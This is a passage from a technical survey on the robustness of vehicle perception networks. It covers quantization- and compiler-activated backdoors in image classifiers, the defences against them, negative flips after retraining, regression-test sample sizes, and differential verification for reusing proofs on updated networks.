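Some attacks need no backdoor. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao et al., 2022) describes DIVA, which searches for a small change to an image that makes the quantized network give a wrong answer but leaves the original model's answer correct. It does this by increasing the difference between the two models' outputs, whereas an ordinary attack such as PGD only tries to make one network fail.

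In the two-input model, for example, a change of 0.1 per coordinate in the worst direction fools only the 4-bit version, while a change of 0.25 fools both versions.

When an image fools only the deployed network, a carmaker can misdiagnose the failure. If an engineer replays the image on the full-precision model, the model returns the correct class and the failure seems to have another cause. The engineer therefore has to replay it on the deployed network. If the carmaker also uses the full-precision model to label images for retraining or select the ones that need attention, the model will pass over the images that the deployed network gets wrong.

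### Behaviour triggered by compilation

*ImpNet* (2022), by Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, shows that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor by inserting code that recognises a trigger and overrides the network's output. The weights stay the same, and neither the training data nor the trained model contains any sign of the backdoor.

Unmodified compilers can also activate a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime. All three merge and reorder operations, which normally changes a network's scores by less than about a millionth.

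The DcL-BD attack splits the network at an activation layer and amplifies the tiny rounding differences from compilation there, so that the second half receives clearly different values after compilation. On six models, the trigger worked no better than chance before compilation and on every image after it. Predictions on clean images stayed the same, and four backdoor detectors found no backdoor in the uncompiled models. Szász and colleagues use the same kind of rounding difference in their environment-dependent networks to deceive verifiers.

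Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found what they call natural triggers in 31 of them. They started from inputs whose two highest scores were almost equal, then isolated the features that made the prediction change after compilation. This confirms that compilation can change predictions near a decision boundary in widely used models. It is weaker evidence that a natural trigger could control the prediction on an arbitrary image, as a planted trigger can.

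DcL-BD relies on floating-point differences, so integer layers offer it less to work with, but any floating-point operations between them may still be vulnerable.

### Defences and their tested limits

Inspecting the deployed network is necessary because the full-precision model may contain no backdoor, but existing detectors may not work on that network. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted an ordinary backdoor in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and ran five detectors on them. The overall detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoor still succeeded on more than 99% of images with the trigger.

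The detectors were weak to begin with, since 20% is only two of the ten combinations of detector and dataset. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign every image to the same class. It still worked on traffic signs when Pandey and Ye simulated 4-bit weights but kept the calculations in floating point. The search follows gradients, so the failure at 8 bits may be gradient masking, which a straight-through gradient might fix. Ma and colleagues found that two other detectors, ABS and MNTD, also missed the backdoor in their quantized networks.

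A tester can instead search for a patch that makes the deployed network's predictions differ from the full-precision model's on many images. The trigger of a quantization-activated backdoor is such a patch, but the search may miss it. A certificate for small changes to every pixel doesn't help, because it doesn't cover patches.

Changing how weights are rounded directly targets the mechanism behind these attacks. Boheng Li and colleagues (2024) propose EFRAP, which rounds selected weights away from the nearest value to disrupt a hidden backdoor while keeping each layer's activations close to the original. The QURA paper accepts that changing the quantization algorithm can stop backdoors planted during training, but claims that QURA can adapt to existing defences. EFRAP also produces a different quantized network, so the carmaker has to repeat any robustness tests and proofs.

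The evidence on adding random noise to the weights before quantization is contradictory. Ma and colleagues recommend it as a simple and effective defence. Hong and colleagues added noise as large as the rounding errors and still measured a backdoor success rate of about 99% at 8 bits. They had trained their backdoor to survive several bit widths, which may also have made it more resistant to noise.

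Retraining has better support as a defense. When Hong and colleagues retrained all layers of a ResNet18 on a small part of the training data and then quantized it, backdoor success fell to 11% at 8 bits and 10% at 4 bits, about the normal rate for CIFAR-10. When they retrained only the last layer to adapt a network with a backdoor to a new task, it still assigned 70% of images with the trigger to a single class, though not the one the attacker had chosen. They did not test retraining after quantization, which would change the low-precision weights directly.

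Retraining on clean images can also destroy a hardened network's robustness, as it did in experiments by Li, Meng and colleagues. A carmaker that retrains a network to remove a possible backdoor therefore needs to include attacked images and measure robustness again.

A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the weights were harmless when the supplier signed them. A reproducible build also checks the conversion, because a second team converts the same weights with a separately obtained copy of the tools and compares the results. If that copy is clean, a difference can expose QURA or a modified compiler such as ImpNet's. The comparison would not expose DcL-BD or the attacks of Hong, Ma and their colleagues, because clean tools also activate those backdoors.

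The comparison also needs the same calibration images, settings and software versions. With TensorRT, the team must also fix the choice of kernels, or two untampered builds may differ. Looking for weights that the tool did not round to the nearest value is a poor substitute for this comparison, because legitimate methods such as AdaRound also choose the rounding direction to improve accuracy.

### Object detectors and vehicle toolchains

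Almost all of these results concern image classifiers. Wang and colleagues also attacked two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, on a standard set of photographs, with results in a supplement. Because their attack needs no trigger in the image, an ordinary accuracy test of the quantized detector should reveal it. The traffic-sign experiments are closer to driving, but those networks only classify signs and don't have to find them in a street scene.

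TVM is the closest link to a vehicle toolchain, because Texas Instruments adapts it for its TDA4x processors. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran their compiler experiments on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics card, so their results do not show whether the attack survives TI's changes or its 8-bit accelerator. No published experiment appears to test a quantization-activated backdoor on TIDL or on TensorRT for DRIVE OS. Vehicle networks may still be vulnerable, since the backdoors of Hong, Ma and their colleagues require only that the buyer round a full-precision model to low precision.

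## How retraining changes robustness from one version to the next

Quantization and compilation start from a fixed set of trained weights, but an over-the-air update usually brings new weights, from a training run with more driving data or a different architecture. Even if the new network makes fewer errors on average, it can fail on images that the old one handled correctly.

### Negative flips

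*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as an image that the old model classifies correctly and the new one does not. The negative flip rate is the fraction of test images that are negative flips. Two ResNet-152 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, replacing one model with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of all images and corrects errors on another 5.2%.

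Yan and colleagues also trained the smaller ResNet-18 twice on the same data. The two networks had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. About 3,200 of the 50,000 test images (6.44%) were negative flips, meaning the first network classified them correctly and the second did not. If the networks had made their errors independently, the negative flip rate would have been about 21%, so many but not all of their errors were on the same images.

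Training minimises an average loss, and many sets of weights reach nearly the same average. The starting weights and the order of the training images influence which set a run ends with. Each set puts the decision boundary in a slightly different place, so the errors fall on different images. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that small margins make flips more likely, because a slight shift of the boundary is enough to cause one. In Yan and colleagues' tests, flipped images had relatively high uncertainty, but so did many others, so an engineer could not have used uncertainty to identify the flips in advance.

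Adding training data does not prevent flips. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per class, which resembles an update with new fleet data, the error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 4.0% of the images flipped. Starting from the old weights did not prevent flips either.

Their remedy, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

[α + β · 1(old model correct)] · ½‖new scores − old scores‖²

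The term 1(...) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty pulls the new model towards the old one on every training image, and more strongly where the old one was right. With α = 1 and β = 5, the ResNet-18's flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, and its error rate rose only to 30.47%. Raising β to 20 made both rates worse. Averaging the scores of 16 networks in each version lowered the flip rate further, to 1.70%, but a car would have to run 16 networks on every frame.

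### Robustness negative flips

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition of a negative flip to attacks. A robustness negative flip is an image on which the old version withstood the attack but the new version does not. The tester attacks each version separately, so the two versions usually receive different altered images from the same perturbation set.

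Suppose a tester attacks two versions of a network on the same 1,000 cases:

| | Version 2 withstands | Version 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 withstands | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Version 1 fails | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, or from 600 to 640 of 1,000 cases, but 50 cases lose their protection. These are 5% of all cases and 8.3% of those that version 1 protected. The totals don't show this loss, since they are compatible with any number of lost cases from 0 to 360. A significance test doesn't show it either. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as 90 gains to 50 losses would occur only about once in a thousand tests, so version 2 is better on average. But if the 50 lost cases are pedestrians at dusk and the 90 gains are parked cars, the update may still make the car more dangerous.

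Angioni and colleagues measured such losses on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of hardened models. They attacked 2,000 test images at ε = 8/255 with 50 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Replacing a model with one of higher average robustness produced robustness negative flips on roughly 2% to 6% of the images. The models differed in architecture and training method, so retraining one network on slightly more data might cause fewer flips. Some of the flips may also be false, because the attack may have missed an adversarial image for the old model.

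### Robustness-congruent adversarial training

To reduce these flips, Angioni and colleagues fine-tune the new model with a method they call RCAT. For each training image, an attack looks for the altered image x′ with the highest loss, and training then lowers that loss:

γ · L(y, f(x′)) + α · D(f(x′), f_src(x′)) + β · 1(f_old correct at x′) · D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

L is the ordinary classification loss for the correct label y, and D is half the squared distance between two models' scores. The α term keeps the network f close to f_src, the improved model from which fine-tuning starts. The β term pulls f towards the old version f_old on inputs where that version resists the attack. The three weights add up to 1.

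They compared RCAT with plain replacement, with Yan and colleagues' method (PCT), and with PCAT, which applies the PCT loss to attacked images. The table shows averages over the ten updates in which plain replacement caused the most robustness flips. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Update method | Clean error | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
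| Plain replacement | 12.1 | 2.9 | 39.2 | 4.9 |
| PCT | 7.4 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 16.0 |
| PCAT | 9.5 | 1.7 | 43.6 | 7.1 |
| RCAT | 10.4 | 1.9 | 39.5 | 4.7 |

PCT has the best results in the two columns that an ordinary accuracy test covers, but it more than triples robustness flips. RCAT avoids this increase and lowers clean error. However, it reduces the robustness flip rate by an average of only 0.18 percentage points compared with plain replacement, or fewer than 4 images in 2,000, and it made the rate worse in three of the ten updates. The experiment supports RCAT as a way to improve accuracy without losing average robustness, but it is weak evidence that RCAT preserves robustness on individual images.

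Angioni and colleagues also prove that limiting regression between versions need not slow learning. With n training images, the error still approaches the best achievable value at the usual rate of 1/√n. This result concerns averages over a growing dataset, so it does not guarantee that the network stays robust on any particular pedestrian after retraining.

Another approach keeps the old model running. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that choose between the old and new predictions, or combine them, for each input. A car would need enough computing power to run both networks, and an attacker could target the rule that chooses between them.

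### Fine-tuning a hardened network

Manufacturers may fine-tune an existing network on new images instead of training one from scratch. If none of those images have been attacked, the network can quickly lose its robustness, as Li, Meng and colleagues' hardened ResNet-20 did.

To locate where retraining loses robustness, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues divided a hardened classifier into 17 blocks in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019). Starting from the output end, they reset some of the blocks and retrained those on clean images. Robustness survived when they retrained only the last blocks, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more. *CARTL* (2021) reports the same pattern for networks transferred from one dataset to another. Fine-tuning the last few layers raised both accuracy and robustness, but as more layers were fine-tuned, robustness became negligible even though accuracy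 kept rising.

An engineer can therefore freeze the inner layers, at the price of lower accuracy on the new data. Shafahi and colleagues also tried a penalty on the distance between the old and new networks' activations just before the output layer. They transferred a hardened CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255:

| Inner layers | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
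|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 72.1 | 17.7 |
| Trained, penalty weight 0.1 | 73.4 | 18.6 |
| Trained, penalty weight 0.005 | 79.4 | 17.6 |
| Trained, penalty weight 0.001 | 86.2 | 4.7 |
| Trained, penalty weight 0.0000001 | 89.1 | 0.6 |

With a weight of 0.005, the network gained 7 points of clean accuracy and kept almost all the robustness of the frozen version, even though retraining used no attacked images. The most accurate network in the five rows has almost no robustness left, so clean accuracy is a misleading guide to robustness.

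In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer with seven methods and tracked this loss by attacking the model repeatedly during training, using PGD at ε = 1/255. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for four of the methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. The starting model had no adversarial training, so this experiment does not measure the loss of deliberately built robustness. On a separate dataset, accuracy on images in unfamiliar styles rose and fell with ordinary accuracy. A manufacturer that tests an update only on unusual scenery could therefore see an improvement while resistance to attack declines.

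Clean training probably erodes robustness because its loss does not reward it. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that the network gains accuracy by learning patterns that predict the class well but are easy for an attacker to alter. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a more general mechanism, in which training on a new task changes the weights much as an attack on the old task would. That paper studies forgotten tasks, so applying its mechanism to robustness is conjecture.

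A network can forget its defence against earlier attacks when it is retrained, so adding attacked images to the training solves only part of the problem. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) trains networks against a sequence of attacks and identifies this forgetting as an important problem. Repeating earlier attacks during training and adding a regularisation penalty both reduce the forgetting to some extent.

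### Evidence from object detectors

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, found this kind of forgetting in a YOLOv10 detector they trained to find people. They optimised patches that hide a person, retrained the detector with those patches, optimised new patches against the hardened version, and continued for five rounds.

When each round of retraining used three new patches and none from earlier rounds, each version did worse than its predecessor on the predecessor's patches. The test patches came from the same optimisation as the training patches but were not in the training set, so the predecessor had not simply memorised them. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set removed the regression.

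With one new patch per round, average precision without patches stayed at 0.58 to 0.59 throughout, so an ordinary detection test would have shown almost no difference between the six versions. Bayer and colleagues compared only average precision, so their results do not show how many people one version detected and the next one missed. *Fool the Stoplight* found YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable to patches than YOLOv8, but its comparison has the same limitation. No published study appears to measure robustness negative flips case by case on a driving detector.

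### Why replaying old attacks flatters the new version

The simplest regression test stores the images that fooled version 1 and runs version 2 on them. In the example of 1,000 cases, the stored images cover only the 400 cases on which version 1 failed. The test can find some of the 90 gains but none of the 50 losses, because it has no images from the cases version 1 passed.

Storing the unsuccessful attempts as well helps only a little, because the search aimed them at the weaknesses of version 1. Take version 1 to be the two-input model from the first section, and let retraining produce a different version 2:

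m₁(x) = 0.46·x₁ − 0.34·x₂ + 0.04

m₂(x) = 0.46·x₁ + 0.34·x₂ − 0.75

Both versions classify (1, 1) correctly, with margins of 0.16 for version 1 and 0.05 for version 2. For changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate, the strongest attack on version 1 is (0.9, 1.1), which leaves a margin of 0.08. Version 2 also classifies this stored input correctly when it is replayed, with a margin of 0.038. But a new attack on version 2 that lowers both coordinates to 0.9 reduces its margin to −0.03. The replay therefore misses a robustness negative flip, since version 1 withstands every change of this size and version 2 does not.

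The detector experiments support this. When Bayer and colleagues used one patch per round, every hardened version resisted the original type of patch better than the ordinary detector did, but patches optimised against hardened versions did much more damage on average.

### A regression test for a new version

Replay is still useful for checking that known failures have not returned. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a frozen set of important cases and past failures whenever the model changes. The paper concerns language models, but the same routine suits a perception network. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) makes such a set harder to pass by accident by turning one driving failure into varied scenarios with the same cause. Engineers can rerun these after an update to see whether the fault has disappeared or only shifted to other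 scenarios.

The rest of the test needs new attacks:

1. Draw test cases that played no part in training, and attack the deployed network of each version with the same methods, number of steps and number of random starts.
2. Run every image that fools version 2 on version 1 too. If it fools both, version 1 never had the robustness it seemed to have, and the case is not a true flip.
3. Attack version 1 a second time with different random starts. The number of cases that change their result shows how much of the apparent flip rate comes from the search itself.
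4. Record each case as kept, lost, gained or still failing, and report the losses without subtracting the gains.

For a detector, a case is an object in a scene, and the limit on the flip rate should depend on the hazard. A manufacturer might allow 0.1% for pedestrians in the vehicle's path, 1% for false detections that trigger braking, and 5% for vans labelled as trucks. Gains in one hazard class must not offset losses in another.

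A test of the whole driving system can show whether a changed detection leads to dangerous driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a search for scenarios in which an update changes safety-relevant behaviour. Because a driving scene rarely has one correct response, the search uses rules about pairs of scenes. A rule might require that the car not speed up when a pedestrian is added. The search varies both the scene and the change to it, looking for pairs where one version breaks the rule much more severely than the other. On InterFuser, a driving system that runs in the CARLA simulator, it found more distinct severe differences than simpler searches did. These scenarios contain ordinary traffic and weather, so they complement attacks on the camera image.

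### How many cases a flip limit requires

To bound the share of protected cases that an update breaks, the tester draws n independent cases that version 1 withstood. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.0099, so a test with no flips in 300 cases bounds the flip rate at about 1% for the attack used.

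The table gives the number of cases needed for other limits and for tests that allow one or two flips. The tester has to choose the number of flips allowed before running the test.

| Limit on the flip rate | No flips | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The cases must be independent, which consecutive video frames are not. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames but perhaps only one pedestrian. If the tester takes 10 frames from each of 30 scenes, and results within a scene have a correlation of 0.9, the sample is equivalent to roughly 33 independent cases. Even if no results flip, the upper bound on the flip rate is about 9%.

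Each hazard class needs its own sample. With ten classes at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 40%. Raising the confidence to 99.5% per class lowers that chance to 5%, but a 1% limit then requires 528 cases per class. After a version fails, the next one also needs a new sample. If engineers retrain until the network passes on the same 300 cases, the result is no longer evidence of how it performs on other cases.

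An ordinary update would rarely pass a test that allows no flips in 300 cases. At a flip rate of 2%, the low end of what Angioni and colleagues measured, the chance of passing is about 0.2%. Even a version with a true rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, would pass only 22% of the time. To accept good versions more reliably, a manufacturer needs a larger sample that allows a few flips, but attacking thousands of cases on two versions takes far more computation than replaying an archive.

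## Carrying a proof over to a changed network

Regression testing with adversarial attacks can find images on which a new version of a network is no longer robust, but it cannot prove that there are none. A new proof can, but it requires repeating the whole verification. If the change is small, an engineer may be able to keep the old proof by showing that the new network's scores stay close to the old one's.

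### The bridging inequality

Let m₁(x) be the old network's margin at input x and m₂(x) the new network's. Suppose a verifier has proved that m₁(x) is at least m for every input in the perturbation set, and a second analysis has proved that the two margins never differ by more than d in that set. Then

m₂(x) ≥ m₁(x) − d ≥ m − d

for every input in the set, so the new network is robust whenever m is greater than d.

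In the two-weight example from the first section, m is 0.08. With 4-bit weights of 0.4 and −0.4, the margin falls by 0.06·x₁ + 0.06·x₂. Both inputs can be as high as 1.1, so d is about 0.13, which is more than m, and the proof does not carry over. With 8 bits, the scale is 1.4/127, or about 0.011, and the weights become about 0.463 and −0.342. The margin changes by at most about 0.002, so the old proof covers the 8-bit network, which keeps a margin of at least 0.078.

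The new network can fail the check without being vulnerable. If retraining halved the bias and both weights, every prediction would stay the same. But the margin at (1.1, 0.9) would drop from 0.24 to 0.12, so d would be 0.12 and the check would fail.

The engineer needs the value of m, so a list of the certified images is not enough. The margin also has to cover the total shift from successive changes. If quantization can shift it by 0.002 and a different choice of kernels by another 0.001, m has to exceed 0.003.

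### Analysing both networks together

Computing the range of each network's margin and subtracting one range from the other gives a very loose bound on d. The subtraction pairs the lowest value of one margin with the highest value of the other, although both networks always receive the same input. In the example, the original margin lies between 0.08 and 0.24 and the 8-bit margin between 0.081 and 0.242. Subtracting these ranges allows a difference of up to 0.16, which is about 90 times the true maximum and twice m.

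Differential verification avoids this by tracking the difference itself from layer to layer. Let y₁ and y₂ be the activations that enter a layer in the old and new networks, and W₁ and W₂ the layer's weights. Then

W₂y₂ − W₁y₁ = W₂(y₂ − y₁) + (W₂ − W₁)y₁.

The term W₂(y₂ − y₁) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (W₂ − W₁)y₁ adds the effect of this layer's weight change. Murray's bound on floating-point error grows in the same way. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. If a ReLU's input is positive in both networks, the difference passes through unchanged, and if it is negative in both, the difference becomes zero. The analysis has to approximate only when the sign is uncertain.

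In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) first tested their tool on two identical copies of a network. ReluDiff proved in less than a second that the outputs match, while ReluVal, a verifier for single networks, timed out after several hours. They then truncated the weights of digit classifiers from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point and tried to prove that this changes the scores by less than 1 when each pixel may vary by up to 3 brightness levels. ReluDiff proved all 100 cases in 78 seconds total for a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. It proved only 22 for a network with four layers of 1,024, with a limit of 30 minutes per case.

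*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightened the approximation. When the sign of a ReLU's input is uncertain, ReluDiff bounds the difference between the two networks at that neuron with fixed numbers, while NeuroDiff uses bounds that vary with the input. NeuroDiff also represents some differences as separate variables so that errors can cancel in later layers. On the network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, this reduced the average bound from 0.59 to 0.20 for changes of 3 brightness levels, and from 3.80 to 1.30 for changes of 8. NeuroDiff also proved 99 of 100 cases in which 24 randomly chosen pixels could take any value, averaging 79 seconds per case. An improved version of ReluDiff proved one of them.

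These results provide little evidence about quantization to 8-bit integers. Truncation to 16-bit floating point changes most weights by less than 0.1%, whereas rounding to a shared integer grid can change a small weight by a large fraction of its value.

### Pruned networks and confident predictions

Pruning or retraining a network usually changes the weights more. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that describes each neuron's value as a weighted sum of variables shared by both networks. The team tested it on a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons and a version with 5% of those neurons pruned. Within two minutes per case, VeryDiff proved in 352 of 701 cases that every score differed by less than 1 between the two networks. α,β-CROWN, given the two networks joined into one, proved this in 175. In a separate comparison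 on digit classifiers, VeryDiff was faster than NeuroDiff by a median factor of 4.5 on the cases both solved.

For a bridging argument, all these bounds have to cover the margin between two classes' scores, but Teuber and colleagues point out that NeuroDiff's program checks only one output, usually the score of the predicted class. As with two compiled builds, if each score can change by up to 1, the margin can change by up to 2. An engineer can avoid this doubling by making the margin an output, which only requires subtracting one class's last-layer weights from the other's.

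Teuber and colleagues found that differential verification doesn't help to prove directly, without using the old margin, that both networks always choose the same class, and that it even slows the proof down. The bridging inequality explains why it doesn't help: even a very small bound on the difference between the networks can't rule out a change of class if the old margin may be arbitrarily close to zero.

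Their solution is to require agreement only where the old network is confident. If it assigns a class a probability of at least δ, that class's score must exceed every other by at least

ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

This is about 2.2 for a confidence of 90% and 4.6 for 99%. The old network's confidence thus supplies the m in the bridging inequality, and the proof can cover a large region of inputs instead of a small set around one image. The proof shows only that the two networks agree, so the new network may repeat the old one's confident errors.

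Teuber and colleagues tried this on small networks that classify particle jets, with 16 inputs and two to four layers of 20 to 80 neurons. They pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons and then trained the networks further. Of the benchmark's 1,600 claims of agreement, many of which may be false, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of about 325 on the claims that both proved.

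A bridging argument is sound only if both of its bounds are sound. Teuber and colleagues warn that earlier tools for comparing networks lack a principled argument that floating-point rounding cannot invalidate their results.

### Bounding the error from integer quantization

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff do not model the rounding of activations. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives the example of a tiny network with 4-bit numbers, whose output error is at most 0.044 when only the weights are rounded but reaches 0.067 when the activations are rounded too.

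QEBVerif pairs each neuron in the full-precision model with its integer counterpart and bounds their difference layer by layer, allowing half a quantization step for each rounding. Clamping adds cases to the analysis because an integer neuron can also reach its upper limit. If the resulting bound is too loose, QEBVerif encodes both networks as one mixed-integer linear program and uses a solver to get an exact answer.

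The table shows the layer-by-layer results for digit classifiers when each pixel's brightness can change by up to 3 levels. Each width is that of the interval that must contain the error in the predicted class's score, averaged over 30 images. "Separate" means analysing each network alone and subtracting the ranges.

| Hidden layers | Width at 8 bits, separate | Width at 8 bits, QEBVerif | Width at 4 bits, QEBVerif | QEBVerif's time at 8 bits |
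|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 7.95 | 1.02 | 3.14 | 1.4 s |
| 2 of 100 | 24.58 | 2.14 | 7.11 | 2.8 s |
| 3 of 100 | 55.42 | 3.48 | 14.90 | 4.6 s |
| 2 of 512 | 32.43 | 2.39 | 11.11 | 21 s |
| 4 of 1,024 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 50.30 | 274 s |

The joint analysis is up to 36 times tighter, but its bounds still loosen as networks get deeper. For the largest network at 8 bits, the interval bounding the change in one score is 6.2 wide, so it allows an error of at least 3.1. If the bound for the competing class's score is similar, the proof carries over only if the original network's margin stays above about 6 throughout the perturbation set. The actual errors are probably much smaller, since quantization barely changed this network's accuracy (97.97% before and 98.01% at 8 bits).

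The solver can close part of this gap. On tasks that excluded the largest network, the layer-by-layer analysis settled 60%. Adding the solver raised this to 86%, and giving it the difference bounds as extra constraints raised it to 89%. Each task could take up to an hour on 24 threads.

QEBVerif needs two adjustments before an engineer can use it for a vehicle network. It bounds only the predicted class's score, so the engineer has to extend it to the margin. It also assumes that scales are powers of two, as the exact verifiers for quantized networks do. *SimCert* (2026) is instead designed to produce probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original.

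### Reusing parts of the old proof

If m does not exceed d, the verifier has to analyse the new network itself, but it can still reuse parts of the old proof. One such part is a proof template, a set of values at an inner layer for which the verifier has already proved that the prediction cannot change. Suppose a template contains all values of two neurons with h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 1 and 3, and the margin is h₂ − 0.4·h₁. The margin is then at least 1 − 0.4·2 = 0.2. If a new perturbation set leads only to values inside this template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

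*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) applies templates to many perturbations while the network stays unchanged, and reports that up to 95% of the proofs matched a template. After an update, the verifier has to check each template again. If the margin in the example becomes 0.9·h₂ − 0.4·h₁, its lower bound is 0.1 and the template still works. If it becomes 0.7·h₂ − 0.4·h₁, the lower bound is −0.1 and the template can no longer be used. One successful check can save work on many images.

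FANC transfers bounds from one network to several approximate versions of it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this transfer as heuristic, so the verifier still has to confirm the bounds on the new weights.

A high match rate does not guarantee a large speed-up, because the verifier still has to analyse the layers before the template. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) measured both on an unchanged digit classifier. An existing strategy for reusing templates matched 58% of queries and made verification 1.28 times as fast. A strategy tuned to the workload raised the match rate to 85% but the speed-up only to 1.41 times. With simpler interval bounds, the existing strategy gained just 2%. According to the paper, careless reuse can make verification slower.

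IVAN, the tool in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), reuses the way a complete verifier divided the original problem. Such a verifier splits a hard case in two by assuming that one ReLU is on in one half and off in the other, and repeats this until it can settle every part, which produces a tree of splits. In the paper's example, the original proof needs four splits and nine runs of the bounding analysis. Verifying an updated network produces the same tree, so starting from its five leaves would require only five runs.

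Skipping the intermediate steps can save at most about half the runs, because a tree with n end points has 2n − 1 nodes. IVAN can save more by also reordering the splits. An unsuitable tree slows verification but does not produce a false certificate, because the verifier computes new bounds for the updated network at every end point.

*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses smaller pieces of the original proof. When a solver proves that a combination of ReLU states cannot lead to an adversarial example, it can often identify a small subset of the constraints that is enough for the proof. MUC-G4 tests whether the same subset is enough for a compressed network. Many subsets remained valid after quantization, which suggests that most ReLUs kept their states, but after pruning the search required more computation. The paper acknowledges that the method may be too slow overall, mainly because it uses a conventional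 linear-programming solver.

The learned-conflicts method is a recent approach to incremental verification. When the property or the input region changes, it reuses what a solver has already ruled out, but it assumes that the network stays the same.

### Reusing smoothing certificates

Randomized smoothing has its own version of the bridging argument, with probabilities in place of margins. Suppose the old network returns the leading class for at least a fraction p_A of noisy copies, and the new network disagrees with the old one on at most a fraction ζ of them. The new network then returns that class with probability at least p_A − ζ. If this is above one half, the certified radius is at least

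R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the old radius is 0.64. A disagreement rate of 1% reduces it only to 0.61.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, use this to certify quantized and pruned networks up to 4.1 times as fast as starting again. It is faster because small probabilities take fewer samples to estimate precisely. For the same absolute precision, estimating a probability of 0.9 takes about nine times as many noisy copies as estimating one of 0.01. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which adapts the method to models that process both images and text, gives an example with 10,000 copies instead of 100,000.

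The method needs a record of the old noise so that both networks process the same noisy copies. It saves little computation when p_A is close to 1, because a direct estimate for the new network then takes just as little. The new certificate's chance of error is the old estimate's plus that of ζ.

### Continuous verification for driving

In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) study a driving network that is updated repeatedly. They consider fine-tuning, which alters the weights, and new driving data, which enlarges the set of inputs that the proof has to cover. They give conditions under which an engineer only needs to reanalyse a small part of the network, and they evaluate the approach on a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose network finds the next waypoint in a camera image.

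Some results from the old proof can be reused after a network is fine-tuned. One is a state abstraction, a set that encloses all the values a layer can produce. If fine-tuning changes only the first two layers, and the second layer's new outputs still fall within its old set, the rest of the proof still holds. Another is a network abstraction, a simpler network whose behaviour encloses that of the original. It can be reused if it also encloses the behaviour of the fine-tuned network.

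Lipschitz constants help when the weights stay the same but new inputs appear. Suppose the margin is at least 0.5 on the old input set and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. For new inputs within 0.1 of the old set, the margin is still at least 0.5 − 4 · 0.1 = 0.1.

### Changes that defeat reuse

Large weight changes make d too large for the bridging check to pass. In the previous section's replay example, version 2 had a margin of 0.46·x₁ + 0.34·x₂ − 0.75. This differs from version 1's margin by up to 0.178, which is more than the m of 0.08, so the check fails. The failure is justified because version 2 misclassifies (0.9, 0.9). Pruning can cause large differences too. Teuber and colleagues also tested aircraft collision-avoidance networks from which other researchers had removed 5% to 30% of the neurons, and VeryDiff found outputs that differed by more than the allowed 0.05 in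 153 of 306 cases.

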